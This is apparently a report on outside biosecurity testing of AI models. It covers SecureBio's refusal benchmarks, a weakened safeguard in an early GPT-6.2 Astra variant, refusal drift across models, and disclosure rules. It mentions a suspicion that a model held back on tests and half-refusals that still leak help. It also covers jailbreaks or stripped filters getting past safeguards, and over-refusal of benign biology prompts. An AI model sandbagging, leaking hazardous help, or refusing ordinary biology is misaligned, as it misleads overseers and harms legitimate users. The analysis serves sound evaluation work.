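Leaving out refusals works well when a model refuses few questions, but it can mislead when a model refuses many. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the pathogen test, yet its corrected score was higher than GPT-5.5's. That score depends only on the few questions it answered, which may have been the easy ones. SecureBio's charts for the GPT-5.5 report fade the results of models that refused more than a quarter of a test and add a warning sign for models that refused more than 90% of the pathogen test.

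The correction also can't detect a model that answers but holds back. thezvi suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of this and thought he saw possible signs in its answers to SecureBio. If he is right, SecureBio's finding of no distinct step up is less reassuring.

### The safeguard that had almost stopped working

The most important finding was that the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its filters off, refused 2.1% of requests on the screening benchmark. GPT-6 Astra had refused all of them under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused every request. The production variants had filters, which blocked every request throughout the assessment.

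The filters would therefore have blocked ordinary users from getting this kind of help even if OpenAI had launched the early variant. SecureBio argues that the weakness still mattered because an attacker might get past the filters with a jailbreak, and a developer may turn them off for trusted customers. Without the filters, the early variant would have refused about two of every 100 such requests, while the updated variant would have refused them all.

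A tester with access only to the production variants would have recorded 100% in both October and November and missed the problem. A developer that wants credit for outside testing can give a tester only the finished product. The result would be accurate but could not show whether the product depended on a single layer of protection.

In some runs, the early variant replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and then kept helping. SecureBio did not count this as a refusal, because the help might still apply to the harmful version. The 2.1% refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that the model directly helped with a dangerous request in the other 97.9% of cases.

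A high refusal rate can also include responses that give some help. In April, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it could not assist and then supplied part of the answer. On one task, every run contained a statement of refusal, yet some still earned marks. Readers need to know whether SecureBio counted only the opening statement or checked the rest of the response to interpret the 100% refusal rate for the updated GPT-6.2 Astra.

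The perfect score also came after SecureBio had reported problems to OpenAI. OpenAI may have strengthened the model's refusals generally, or only for requests like those on this benchmark. SecureBio could find out which by testing related tasks that it had not reported to OpenAI. A perfect score also can't rule out rare failures if the benchmark is small. With 100 independent requests, it would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

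### What readers learned after the fix

Publishing this finding in December carried little risk. OpenAI had never released the early variant to the public, so an attacker could not use it. SecureBio could name the model and the kind of task, and give the exact refusal rate. An attacker might learn from this that the model's trained refusals had once failed on this subject, but not how to get past the filters. The toxin study was harder to publish safely, because some of the redesigned sequences still got past the updated screening software.

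Before then, OpenAI had published a system card for the release, with a section on SecureBio's tests. thezvi summarized that section as saying that SecureBio "found some improvements and some regressions". OpenAI also mentioned in the card that it had adjusted what the models would refuse. Readers could not have worked out from these two facts alone that an early variant had refused 2.1% of requests on a high-risk benchmark, or that an outside tester had reported it.

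OpenAI decided what went into its system card and, without an independent report, would also have decided whether the public heard about a problem it had already fixed. A company could innocently leave out such a problem, since a system card is supposed to describe the model people can use. But if every company did this, outsiders would read only about models that had passed, and could not tell how often a serious fault had almost reached the public.

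The finding is still useful after the fix because it concerns how OpenAI develops models as well as one discarded variant. On this task, a safeguard in GPT-6 Astra was nearly gone from its successor within two months. It is unclear from SecureBio's summary whether OpenAI's own testers also noticed this. But customers and governments now have a reason to ask whether OpenAI checks each layer of protection separately before every launch. Other developers can check whether their own updates weaken safeguards in the same way.

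SecureBio published 15 days after the launch. The delay probably added little danger, because the production variants had refused every request on the benchmark. It mattered more to people deciding in November how far to trust OpenAI's account of the model. SecureBio had finished its final report four days before the launch and might have been able to publish on the same day, although OpenAI also needed time to check the public version for business secrets.

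Publishing before the launch would have been harder to justify, because it would have announced an unreleased OpenAI product and described a weakness that might still change. A developer that expected this would be less willing to give testers access early, when their findings are most useful.

SecureBio would have faced a harder decision if OpenAI had launched the model without fixing the problem. Describing the weakness could then have helped an attacker, so SecureBio would have had a good reason to withhold the details. Perversely, a developer may therefore avoid embarrassment by leaving a fault unfixed, since a tester has less reason to withhold the details of one that has been fixed. A tester can reduce this problem by announcing that the developer launched the model with a serious finding unresolved, without saying what the finding was. It can publish the details once the developer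 has fixed the fault or a deadline has passed.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio's own rules

SecureBio belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum and helped write AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent assessments, which it says it tries to follow. SecureBio's published *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* explains how it applies AEF-1 and adds some rules of its own.

Under these rules, SecureBio asks for a snapshot as close as possible to the planned release, and for versions without safeguards. It can't force a developer to provide them, but it can disclose which versions it got, and it promises to say publicly if they were not enough to judge the model properly.

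SecureBio withholds hazardous information and protected intellectual property. It decides what is hazardous by checking whether the material is on its BioTIER benchmark's list of prompts that models should refuse, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and government. This resembles the Canadian institute's advice, which UK AISI describes as "selective disclosure".

The GPT-5.5 report shows how this can work. SecureBio quotes one of several half-refusals, in which the model declined to recommend a tool and then more or less recommended one, but replaces the request's purpose and the tools' names with bracketed descriptions. Readers can see how the refusal failed without learning what the model recommended.

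SecureBio shows the developer its report before publication, and the developer can identify confidential business information to be removed. The developer has no authority to remove results to hide poor performance or an unfavourable finding.

It is not always obvious whether a passage is secret or merely embarrassing. OpenAI could have argued that the behaviour of an unreleased variant was confidential information about how it develops its products, or that the 2.1% figure no longer described anything it sold. Accepting either argument would have removed the report's most important finding. SecureBio published the figure, so either OpenAI did not object or the rule worked. But the rules don't name anyone to settle such a dispute.

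SecureBio promises that if it removes something, it will state whether the removal materially affects its conclusions. Anthropic's February risk report included no such statement about its missing seventh route. Even with one, readers would have to trust the organisation that made the redaction, unless a second organisation had read the full version.

The decisions in a case like this one are divided between the developer and the tester.

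| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether an outsider may test the model, when, and which variants | The developer |
| Which tests to run and how to interpret them | SecureBio, though OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's best performance |
| Whether to change the model after a bad result | The developer |
| Which details are too dangerous to publish | SecureBio, sometimes after consulting others |
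| Which details are business secrets | The developer identifies them |
| Whether to publish an independent report | SecureBio |
| Whether to release the model | The developer |

The developer decides whether SecureBio can make its findings, though SecureBio controls them afterward. The Frontier Model Forum, giving the companies' side in its report on outside assessments, writes that developers engage testers at "the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Because the developer judges what those are, a company that expected a bad result could invite testers late or give them only a finished product.

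The rules also leave SecureBio considerable discretion. To keep its findings from being taken out of context, it publishes its own report alongside the company's "for results where public disclosure is appropriate". The rules set no deadline, and in this case OpenAI's card came out 15 days before SecureBio's report. SecureBio's full report includes a review of the assessment against AEF-1, but SecureBio wrote that review itself and had helped to write the standard. An evaluator with no part in the test could do the same review more credibly.

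### Paying for tests and depending on access

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no money for other assessments. It promises to disclose in every public report whether it took funding, and never to accept payment that depends on the result. It also does not give AI developers financial or organisational control over its work.

These rules address the crudest kind of pressure, in which a company pays for a good result, but they can't remove the tester's interest in being invited back. A developer can choose a different tester next time, and outsiders would not know why. At the end of its earlier report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio thanked OpenAI's safety team "for the opportunity to conduct pre-release testing" and looked forward to more work with developers. This is ordinary courtesy, but restaurant and aircraft inspectors do not usually need the owner's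 goodwill to carry out the next inspection.

An outside tester can more easily risk losing a customer if it has other income. In its review of 2025, SecureBio reported several grants, including a multi-year one from the funder Coefficient Giving that let it plan further ahead and hire staff. Grants make SecureBio less dependent on any one company's fees, but it still depends on companies for access to their unreleased models.

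Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the testing the field needs. It proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. A tester would then depend less on the company whose model it was testing. But the companies would still supply the money, and if they also ran the fund, they could favour testers who caused little trouble. The fund would be more credible if people outside the industry chose the testers.

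Developers also depend on SecureBio to some extent. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, so developers that want a credible outside test of biological risk have few alternatives. This gives SecureBio some power to insist on publishing. SecureBio also reserves the right to decline an assessment if it thinks the protections against misuse of its tests are inadequate.

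SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra is some evidence that SecureBio will publish unwelcome findings about a company that gives it access. But it is not a hard test of SecureBio's independence, because the report also reflects well on OpenAI, which acted on the warning within a week. Readers would learn more from how a tester handled a company that ignored its warning and launched anyway, because reporting that would put more strain on the relationship.

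### The experts who spoke to the New York Times

Some testers have taken their findings to a newspaper. In April 2026 the New York Times reported on a small group of biosecurity experts who had tested chatbots, some of them as consultants to AI companies. According to a summary on the news site SFist, the experts said several widely available chatbots had given them detailed information about turning pathogens into weapons.

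David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said a chatbot had volunteered steps in a hypothetical attack. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. The chatbot's developer added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer who has tested AI systems for years, said some chatbots had combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning.

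SFist's account of Relman's test doesn't name the chatbot, the pathogen or the target. Omitting the pathogen and the target withholds details an attacker could use. The decision not to name the chatbot follows the Frontier Model Forum's advice against drawing attention to a weak model, but readers can't tell which company's safeguards Relman found inadequate, and other testers can't check whether he was right.

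SecureBio could test the updated version of GPT-6.2 Astra on the same benchmark and report that its refusal rate had risen from 2.1% to 100%. Relman's judgement that the new safeguards were insufficient may be just as sound, but the public has no comparable figures for it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. They acknowledged that risks remained and said they were strengthening their safeguards. Their reply may be true of each separate fact without addressing the experts' concern, because a model can also select the relevant facts from thousands of papers, put them in order and correct a user's misunderstandings. Neither an alarming transcript nor the companies' reply can show whether this provides uplift, meaning more help than a search engine gives. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models gives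 the companies some support, but it did not include experts or test the planning that worried Esvelt.

The companies' reply also weakens one argument for secrecy. If the chatbots' answers contained only harmless public information, a company would have little reason to stop an independent reviewer from reading the transcripts and publishing an assessment. Publishing the transcripts themselves could still be dangerous, because public facts may be more useful to an attacker when they are well organised than when they are scattered across the literature.

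One transcript can disprove a claim that a chatbot never gives such answers, but it is little evidence of how often the chatbot gives them. If a chatbot gave such an answer in one conversation out of 50, an expert who held 100 independent conversations with it would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one. A chatbot that gave such answers every time could lead to the same newspaper story. Reporters also have good reason to print the most striking example, so readers can't assume that it is typical.

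A reader also can't easily tell from an excerpt whether the answer was correct. An expert can check the science, and SFist reports that other researchers confirmed the kind of answers Esvelt described. But several experts quoted in the story said that carrying out an attack would take a lot of expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

An advantage of going to the press is that the developer has no right to see the story first and remove business secrets from it. An expert can also speak when the company has done too little. The disadvantage is that each expert decides alone whether the public benefit outweighs the danger, which is the situation Bostrom and his colleagues warned about. A careful editor provides a second opinion, but probably knows less about biology than the expert.

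Conversations with experts are still useful because a fixed benchmark can only reveal problems that its designers thought of. Relman noticed that the chatbot was offering ideas he had not asked for, which a multiple-choice test would not have recorded. SecureBio includes such conversations in its assessments. Three of its scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5. They reported that it usually gave general concepts without practical details, but that a harmless-sounding explanation could sometimes weaken its refusals.

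Those are also impressions, but SecureBio published the number of testers, their backgrounds, the hours they spent and what they had not tried. Relman and Esvelt could similarly report how many conversations they held and how many produced a worrying answer, without naming a pathogen. They could also share the transcripts in confidence with a tester such as SecureBio, which could write a hundred similar requests, send them to several chatbots and publish the refusal rates.

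## BioTIER and what happens to a result after the model changes

SecureBio already publishes refusal rates for named models. In July 2026 it introduced the BioTIER benchmark in a paper with results for 52 models from ten developers. While preparing the paper, the team retested four of the models and found that three had changed substantially in less than two months. Readers could not have learned about these changes from developers' model reports, which describe safeguards as they were around launch.

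### What BioTIER measures

BioTIER consists of 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them for general users and answer the other 144. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review.

Marshall and colleagues sort the 398 hazardous prompts into two groups. They want models to refuse 249 of them for everyone except vetted safety testers, because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. The other 149 concern dual-use research, and they think verified scientists should get answers to these. The 144 benign prompts cover 24 subjects, with six prompts each. In ten of these subjects, the prompts are harmless but touch on risky topics, such as how epidemics spread.

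SecureBio sends each prompt ten times, as a single message, and doesn't try to get around the safeguards. If the developer's system reports that it blocked the request, SecureBio records a refusal. Otherwise, three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic vote on whether the reply contains what the user asked for. They count an answer with a warning as an answer, and a vague reply as a refusal. They don't check whether the answer is correct, so bad advice also counts as an answer.

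The most permissive model refused 5.6% of the hazardous prompts, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, the lowest share of any model in the paper.

AI developers and biosecurity researchers can apply to SecureBio for the full set of prompts. The public gets nine samples, without answers. A refusal test doesn't need an answer key, so a leak would be less dangerous than a leak of the Virology Capabilities Test. But the hazardous prompts are still a list of questions that experts think an attacker might ask. A developer with the list could also train its filter to block those 398 prompts without improving how well it blocks similar ones. SecureBio keeps some prompts back to detect this.

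Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER, along with Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving. Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the design or analysis and did not review the manuscript before submission.

### The reruns, counted in prompts

SecureBio first tested the four models in May and again on 2 July. It began running BioTIER regularly in the autumn, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reported two more changes.

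| Model and measure | First result | Later result | Number of prompts | 95% margin for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, hazardous prompts refused | 45.5% (May) | 73.5% (July) | 181, then 293 of 398 | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5.5, hazardous prompts refused | 67.2% (May) | 52.3% (July) | 267, then 208 of 398 | 6.7 points |
| Grok 4.20, hazardous prompts refused | 80.2% (May) | 68.0% (July) | 319, then 271 of 398 | 6.0 points |
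| Claude Opus 4.8, hazardous prompts refused | 94.9% (May) | 95.0% (July) | 378 both times | 3.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5, benign prompts answered | 37.3% (29 October) | 56.7% (5 November) | 54, then 82 of 144 | 11.3 points |
| Grok 4.7, hazardous prompts refused | 88.5% (early October) | About 80% (early November) | 352, then 318 of 398 | 5.0 points |

The numbers of prompts are the percentages multiplied by 398 or 144 and rounded. The last column gives an estimate of how far a score could move by chance, since a model may refuse a prompt one time and answer it another.

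The estimate assumes that SecureBio used the same prompts on both dates and that a model's answers to different prompts vary independently. To be cautious, it also treats each test as a single run instead of ten and gives every prompt in a test the same probability of refusal, both of which exaggerate the role of chance. For Opus 5.5, the standard error of the change is √(0.373 × 0.627 ÷ 144 + 0.567 × 0.433 ÷ 144), or about 5.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin of 11.3 points. If SecureBio averaged ten independent runs on each date, the margin would be 3.6 points.

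Opus 4.8 shows no sign of change. The other five changes are larger than their margins, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them.

SecureBio tracks many models and naturally writes about those whose results changed. In 60 comparisons, about three changes would exceed a 95% margin by chance. But even under the cautious assumptions, a change as large as either of the autumn ones would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 comparisons.

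A fault in the test is harder to rule out with arithmetic. SecureBio counts a completely empty reply as a refusal, so a technical problem at a developer could look like a stricter safeguard. The three grading models might also change, but a grading problem would probably have affected the scores of many models at once, and most of the scores SecureBio tracked in the autumn stayed flat.

A refusal rate can make a change look smaller than it is. Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell by about a tenth, but the number of hazardous prompts it answered rose by nearly three-quarters, from about 46 to about 80.

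In October, Opus 5.5 refused about 90 of the 144 benign prompts. Only 60 of the 144 are close to the boundary, so at least 30 of the refusals must have been on ordinary biology. By 5 November it refused about 62, and in principle almost all of those could have been boundary questions. That was a large improvement for biologists in one week, although the model still answered fewer benign prompts than any of the 52 models in the July paper.

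### How the type of refusal points to a filter

A model's refusal arrives as an ordinary text reply, but if a separate filter blocks the request, the developer's system usually returns a code that identifies the block. SecureBio can therefore count the two kinds of refusal separately.

In May, all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals were in the model's own words, but in July almost all were coded blocks. If Google had only trained the model to be more cautious, the model should have written more refusals itself. The codes suggest that Google added a filter or made an existing one stricter, and that the filter also caught the requests the model used to decline. The model's score on benign prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points, so Google apparently blocked around 110 additional hazardous prompts with little effect on other users.

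Both autumn changes also came from coded blocks. Anthropic had launched Opus 5.5 with safeguards similar to those on Claude Fable 5.1. On 9 November, it wrote in the model card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that it had continued to reduce false alarms since Fable 5.1. This fits SecureBio's measurements, but a customer using Opus 5.5 would have had to read another model's card to learn about it. SecureBio cites no explanation from xAI for the change in Grok 4.7, which xAI develops.

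A coded block shows that a filter acted, but it doesn't prove that the model behind the filter stayed the same, because a developer could change both in one update. Running a knowledge test on both dates would help show whether the model had changed too. The variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested before release had very different refusal rates but similar virology scores, as we would expect if only the safeguards changed.

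The form of a refusal also depends on how the tester reaches the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when a filter flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, testers who had connected their own software to the model got an outright refusal. In Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the company's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log. A tester who missed the log could have credited Fable 5 with an answer it didn't write.

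SecureBio's method would fail completely if a developer hid its filter. In June 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic admitting that it had used invisible safeguards on Fable 5 for one category of requests, though not for biology. The company explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust enough for a launch because people can probe them. It now considered using invisible ones "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to give a reason when it blocked a request.

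### Four ways a launch report ages

Developers can change filters within days, often for good reasons. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise filter. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic then rewrote the rules that define what the filter should block, created new training examples from those rules and retrained it. Anthropic put the drop in biology blocks at about 85%, but it gave no figure for harmful and dual-use requests, writing only that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on them. Running BioTIER before and after the update could have supplied that figure.

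A developer can also release an updated model under the same name, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in August. This may affect more of the original report than a new filter would. New weights can change what the model knows, so a reader would have to question the capability scores as well as the refusal rates.

Even if the developer changes nothing, users may learn to get more out of a model by finding better instructions, connecting it to new software or letting it work for longer. Suppose a model correctly converts only 40% of bread recipes for a larger oven because it makes mistakes in arithmetic. A year later, somebody gives it a calculator and it gets 75% right. The original score was accurate when measured, but it now understates what the model can do, and the developer could not tell this from its records.

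A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore gets weaker with time, even if the model never changes. Refusal rates can also become less reliable over time. Marshall and colleagues used single messages in English and did not test jailbreaks, so they caution that a model with a high score might still stop refusing in a longer conversation or in another language.

The remaining problem is that a developer may base its conclusion about a new model on an earlier one. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 to be effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 in the abilities that matter for biological risk. According to thezvi's summary in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the argument on biology was that Anthropic had been comfortable with Claude Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 was weaker.

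### Conclusions inherited from earlier models

Anthropic has reused conclusions in this way several times. In 2025, it ran a shortened set of safeguard tests on Opus 4.1 to check that the risk was still consistent with that of Opus 4, according to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*. In May 2026, it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic later judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 and gave it the same protections as Opus 4.8. It then gave Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5.

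This is a reasonable way to use limited staff time. A weaker model seldom needs a new two-day trial if a stronger one has already passed, and Anthropic did run fresh biology tests on Opus 4.8. But the conclusion about the newest model is only as good as the evidence about the oldest one in the series. In February, Anthropic's evidence on planning an attack still came from a trial with Opus 4, a model from 2025.

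Small improvements can also add up without any single one looking important. SecureBio's scores for OpenAI's models on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 52.0% for GPT-5.5 to about 54%, 58% and 61% for the next three models. No step was larger than the margin of error on a single score, which is about 5.5 points. A developer that compared each model only with the one before could have reported "no significant change" three times while the score rose by nine points. Comparing each new model with the last one given a full set of tests would avoid this.

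The rule behind a conclusion can also change. In May, Anthropic reworded CB-2, its threshold for help with new weapons. The threshold previously covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers models that can stand in for scarce experts in developing weapons that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic regards this as a clarification and believes its earlier arguments still hold.

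The two versions of the threshold could still lead to different verdicts. A model that greatly helped an expert team but could not replace an expert might cross only the old threshold. A model that could replace an expert, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, might cross only the new one. Readers of an older card should therefore check its evidence against the current wording instead of assuming its verdict still applies.

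### Copies that the developer cannot recall

A refusal rate means much less for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The system-level filters run on the developer's servers, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. They can also train the model to stop refusing. BioTIER shows how the original version behaves, but a modified copy might refuse nothing.

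Even in its original version, the best open-weight model in the July paper, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused only 47.1% of the hazardous prompts. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that leading closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in capability. A strict filter on a closed model may therefore protect the public for only a few months, until someone releases an open model with similar capabilities.

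OpenAI tried to account for modified copies before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. Acting as a well-equipped attacker, its researchers trained a copy to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. This copy still fell short of OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High level. In biology, it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI used these findings to support its decision to release the weights.

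This test suits an open-weight model better than a refusal rate does, because it measures what someone could do after removing the safeguards. The result still depends on what OpenAI's staff could achieve in 2025. Training methods and biological software have improved since, and anyone can apply them to a model they have already downloaded. If a later test showed a serious danger, OpenAI could warn people but could not recall the downloaded copies.

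Open weights do make outside checking easier in one way, because a scientist can save the exact files and repeat a test on them years later. With a closed model, the scientist can test only the version the company still offers, behind whatever filter it uses at the time.

### When developers test again

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new risk analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and it may publish an analysis voluntarily when the policy doesn't require one. For Opus 4.8, it tested several snapshots during training and, unless it stated otherwise, reported results for the final snapshot with safeguards on.

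This rule is about the abilities of new models, so neither a retrained filter nor new software that made an old model more useful to an attacker would trigger it. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover safeguards and come out every three to six months, so such changes could eventually appear in them. But SecureBio measured a large change in Opus 5.5 within one week.

Other rules cover more of the ways results become outdated. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy also called for new tests after six months of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, to account for users getting better at using a model. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies when the company makes a major change to how it offers an existing model, such as releasing its weights, and its earlier assessment no longer reasonably fits. Both rules still rely on the company to notice the change and decide whether it matters.

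A numerical trigger would leave less room for argument. A developer could run a fixed set of hazardous prompts every week and promise a full review whenever the refusal rate moved by more than five percentage points. With ten runs on BioTIER's 398 prompts, chance would almost never cause a change that large. The rule would have triggered reviews of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.7. It would have missed the change in Opus 5.5, because that model's refusal rate on hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. The developer would therefore need a similar rule for benign prompts.

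### Dated versions and change logs

The easiest remedy is for reports to date everything and identify the versions of the model and the filter, because "Gemini 3.1 Pro" has had refusal rates of both 46% and 74%. Even careful testers can confuse versions. In its summary for general readers, SecureBio attributes the fall in GPT-5.5's score to GPT-5.5 Pro, a separate model that the team had tested only once.

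Readers can see from its date that a result may be old, but to know whether anything has changed since then, they would need developers to keep a change log. Anthropic's notice about Fable 5 would make a good entry in such a log because it gave the date, the purpose of the change and an estimate of its size.

Anthropic also keeps a public archive, going back to July 2024, of system prompts, the standing instructions that its chat models get before every conversation. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) uses the archive to compare the two models' prompts and writes that no other major AI company publishes its own. Developers could make filters traceable in a similar way without publishing the rules themselves, which might help someone evade the filters.

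A log entry would need a date, a version number and the refusal rates before and after. A developer worried about announcing that it had weakened a filter could leave out the topics affected and publish only the overall rates. But the log would still depend on the developer's honesty, and a developer might not record an accidental change. Such a change probably explains why SecureBio found the safeguard nearly missing from an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

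### Continuous testing from outside

Repeated outside tests can detect changes that a developer doesn't announce. One run of BioTIER on one model takes 5,420 replies, which software can collect and grade without an expert. Running it more often lets SecureBio date a change more precisely. SecureBio could date the change in Opus 5.5 to within a week, but the change in Gemini 3.1 Pro could have happened at any time in a 52-day gap between runs.

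Every run sends the prompts to the developer's servers, so after several months a company could recognise the same 398 hazardous questions in its records and adjust its filter to block them. A rising score might then mean only that the developer had fitted the filter to the test. SecureBio can compare the score with the one on its held-out prompts, but sending those every week would expose them to the developer too. It could run them once or twice a year, or replace some of the prompts each time.

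After a release, SecureBio can usually measure only the responses an ordinary user gets, so it could miss the loss of one layer of protection if the refusal rate stayed steady. Developers could let SecureBio keep using the variants without safeguards after release, at least if it had signed a confidentiality agreement.

### Whether a public tracker helps attackers

SecureBio publishes the refusal rates of named models, so anyone can look up which ones refuse least. It also has a public dashboard of scores on more than a dozen biology measures. An attacker could use both to look for a model that scores high and rarely refuses. The Frontier Model Forum's advice against drawing attention to vulnerable models seems to apply directly.

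Some attackers would have reason to look for less restricted models. In one case that Anthropic described in September, a scientist tried to switch to such models after Claude refused to help. Marshall and colleagues call this "model shopping". For 388 of the 398 hazardous prompts, at least one of the 52 models answered in four or more of its ten attempts. The most permissive model alone did so for 379.

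Given those figures, the tracker also seems to save an attacker little work. An attacker could send ten questions to each of six models in an afternoon and would identify most of the permissive ones immediately. The attacker would also learn whether the answers were any good, which BioTIER does not measure. But without SecureBio, a government or hospital would have far more trouble comparing 52 models fairly or finding out whether one had changed since last month.

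SecureBio withholds the details that would save an attacker more effort. It restricts access to the prompts, and when it found one high-risk topic on which most of the models answered every prompt, it replaced the topic's name with a code in its results. The public can still learn that the gap exists and ask developers about it, and developers with access to the benchmark can find out what to fix.

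The case for the tracker also rests on the hope that publicity will push developers to improve, but there is little evidence so far that it does. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose before the July paper came out, so the paper cannot have caused the rise. Grok 4.7's rate fell while SecureBio was publishing results for named models. Customers and governments may take longer to start using the figures.

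SecureBio could reduce the remaining risk by warning a developer privately and publishing a few weeks later. It should then apply the same delay to every result, so that a missing score would not reveal a weak model. Delay makes less sense for open-weight models, because the people who need to prepare for their misuse gain nothing by waiting.

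## What governments require to be published and what they keep confidential

SecureBio can detect that a model has started to refuse fewer dangerous requests, but it can't make the developer explain why. Governments can, and they can also demand results that a developer would not show the public. In the European Union, a regulator gets the full results of biosecurity evaluations and the public gets a summary. US states mostly require developers to publish summaries and explain what they have removed, and Illinois will add outside auditors in 2028. The US federal government also reviews models before release, but by September 2026 it had not published its rules for these reviews.

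### The full report for the EU's AI Office

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that does not follow it must show that it complies with the Act by other means and report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models.

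The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must always assess four risks, one of which is that a model could make it much easier to build or use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

Before a developer puts such a model on the EU market, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must give all the relevant test results, describe how the developer scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities, and compare the scores with human baselines where these exist. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when the model's abilities are fully elicited. The report includes much of the information recommended in STREAM, but it is written for a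 regulator.

The developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection stops the developer from showing only the most reassuring answers, but five samples can miss dangerous ones. If 20% of the model's answers gave dangerous help, five samples would include at least one of them about 67% of the time. If 5% did, the chance would be only about 23%. The AI Office can therefore ask for more samples.

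The AI Office gets the unredacted report, unless a national security law requires redactions. It normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

The Code also requires a developer to have qualified independent evaluators test the model unless it can't find any or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. SecureBio had 15 between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, though it had already built its benchmarks.

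After launching a model, a developer must give some independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They could then notice if one layer of protection had failed while the others still worked. The developer can't normally delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, but it can do so for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

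### The public summary and the duty to update

The public gets much less. Under the Code, a developer publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary describes the results and safeguards in general terms. The developer can leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code does not require it to mark or explain these omissions.

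The AI Office has the full report, so it could notice if a developer left an unfavourable result out of the summary without good reason. The Code gives scientists and the public no way to challenge an omission themselves.

A developer does not have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different kind of danger or score more than negligibly higher on simple benchmarks. The developer may also disregard minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.

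The earlier model must have been through the Code's full assessment or have gone on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. This seems to prevent a developer from approving a long series of slightly better models by comparing each one only with the last. But the exception for older models is generous, because a developer could compare a new model with one that it had never assessed under the Code.

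A developer must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include:

- one of the conditions that the developer listed in the original report has occurred
- the model's abilities have changed through further training, new tools or more computing power
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
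- better test methods suggest that the original assessment was wrong

These examples cover most of the ways a launch report can become outdated, including some that involve no change by the developer. A developer must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

### California's explained redactions

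The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies more on publication. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature wrote that some developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or good enough to protect the public.

A large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and states how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer can include this in its system card. The law encourages but does not require developers to follow the industry's best reporting practices, so a summary could comply without giving the number of test runs or a human baseline.

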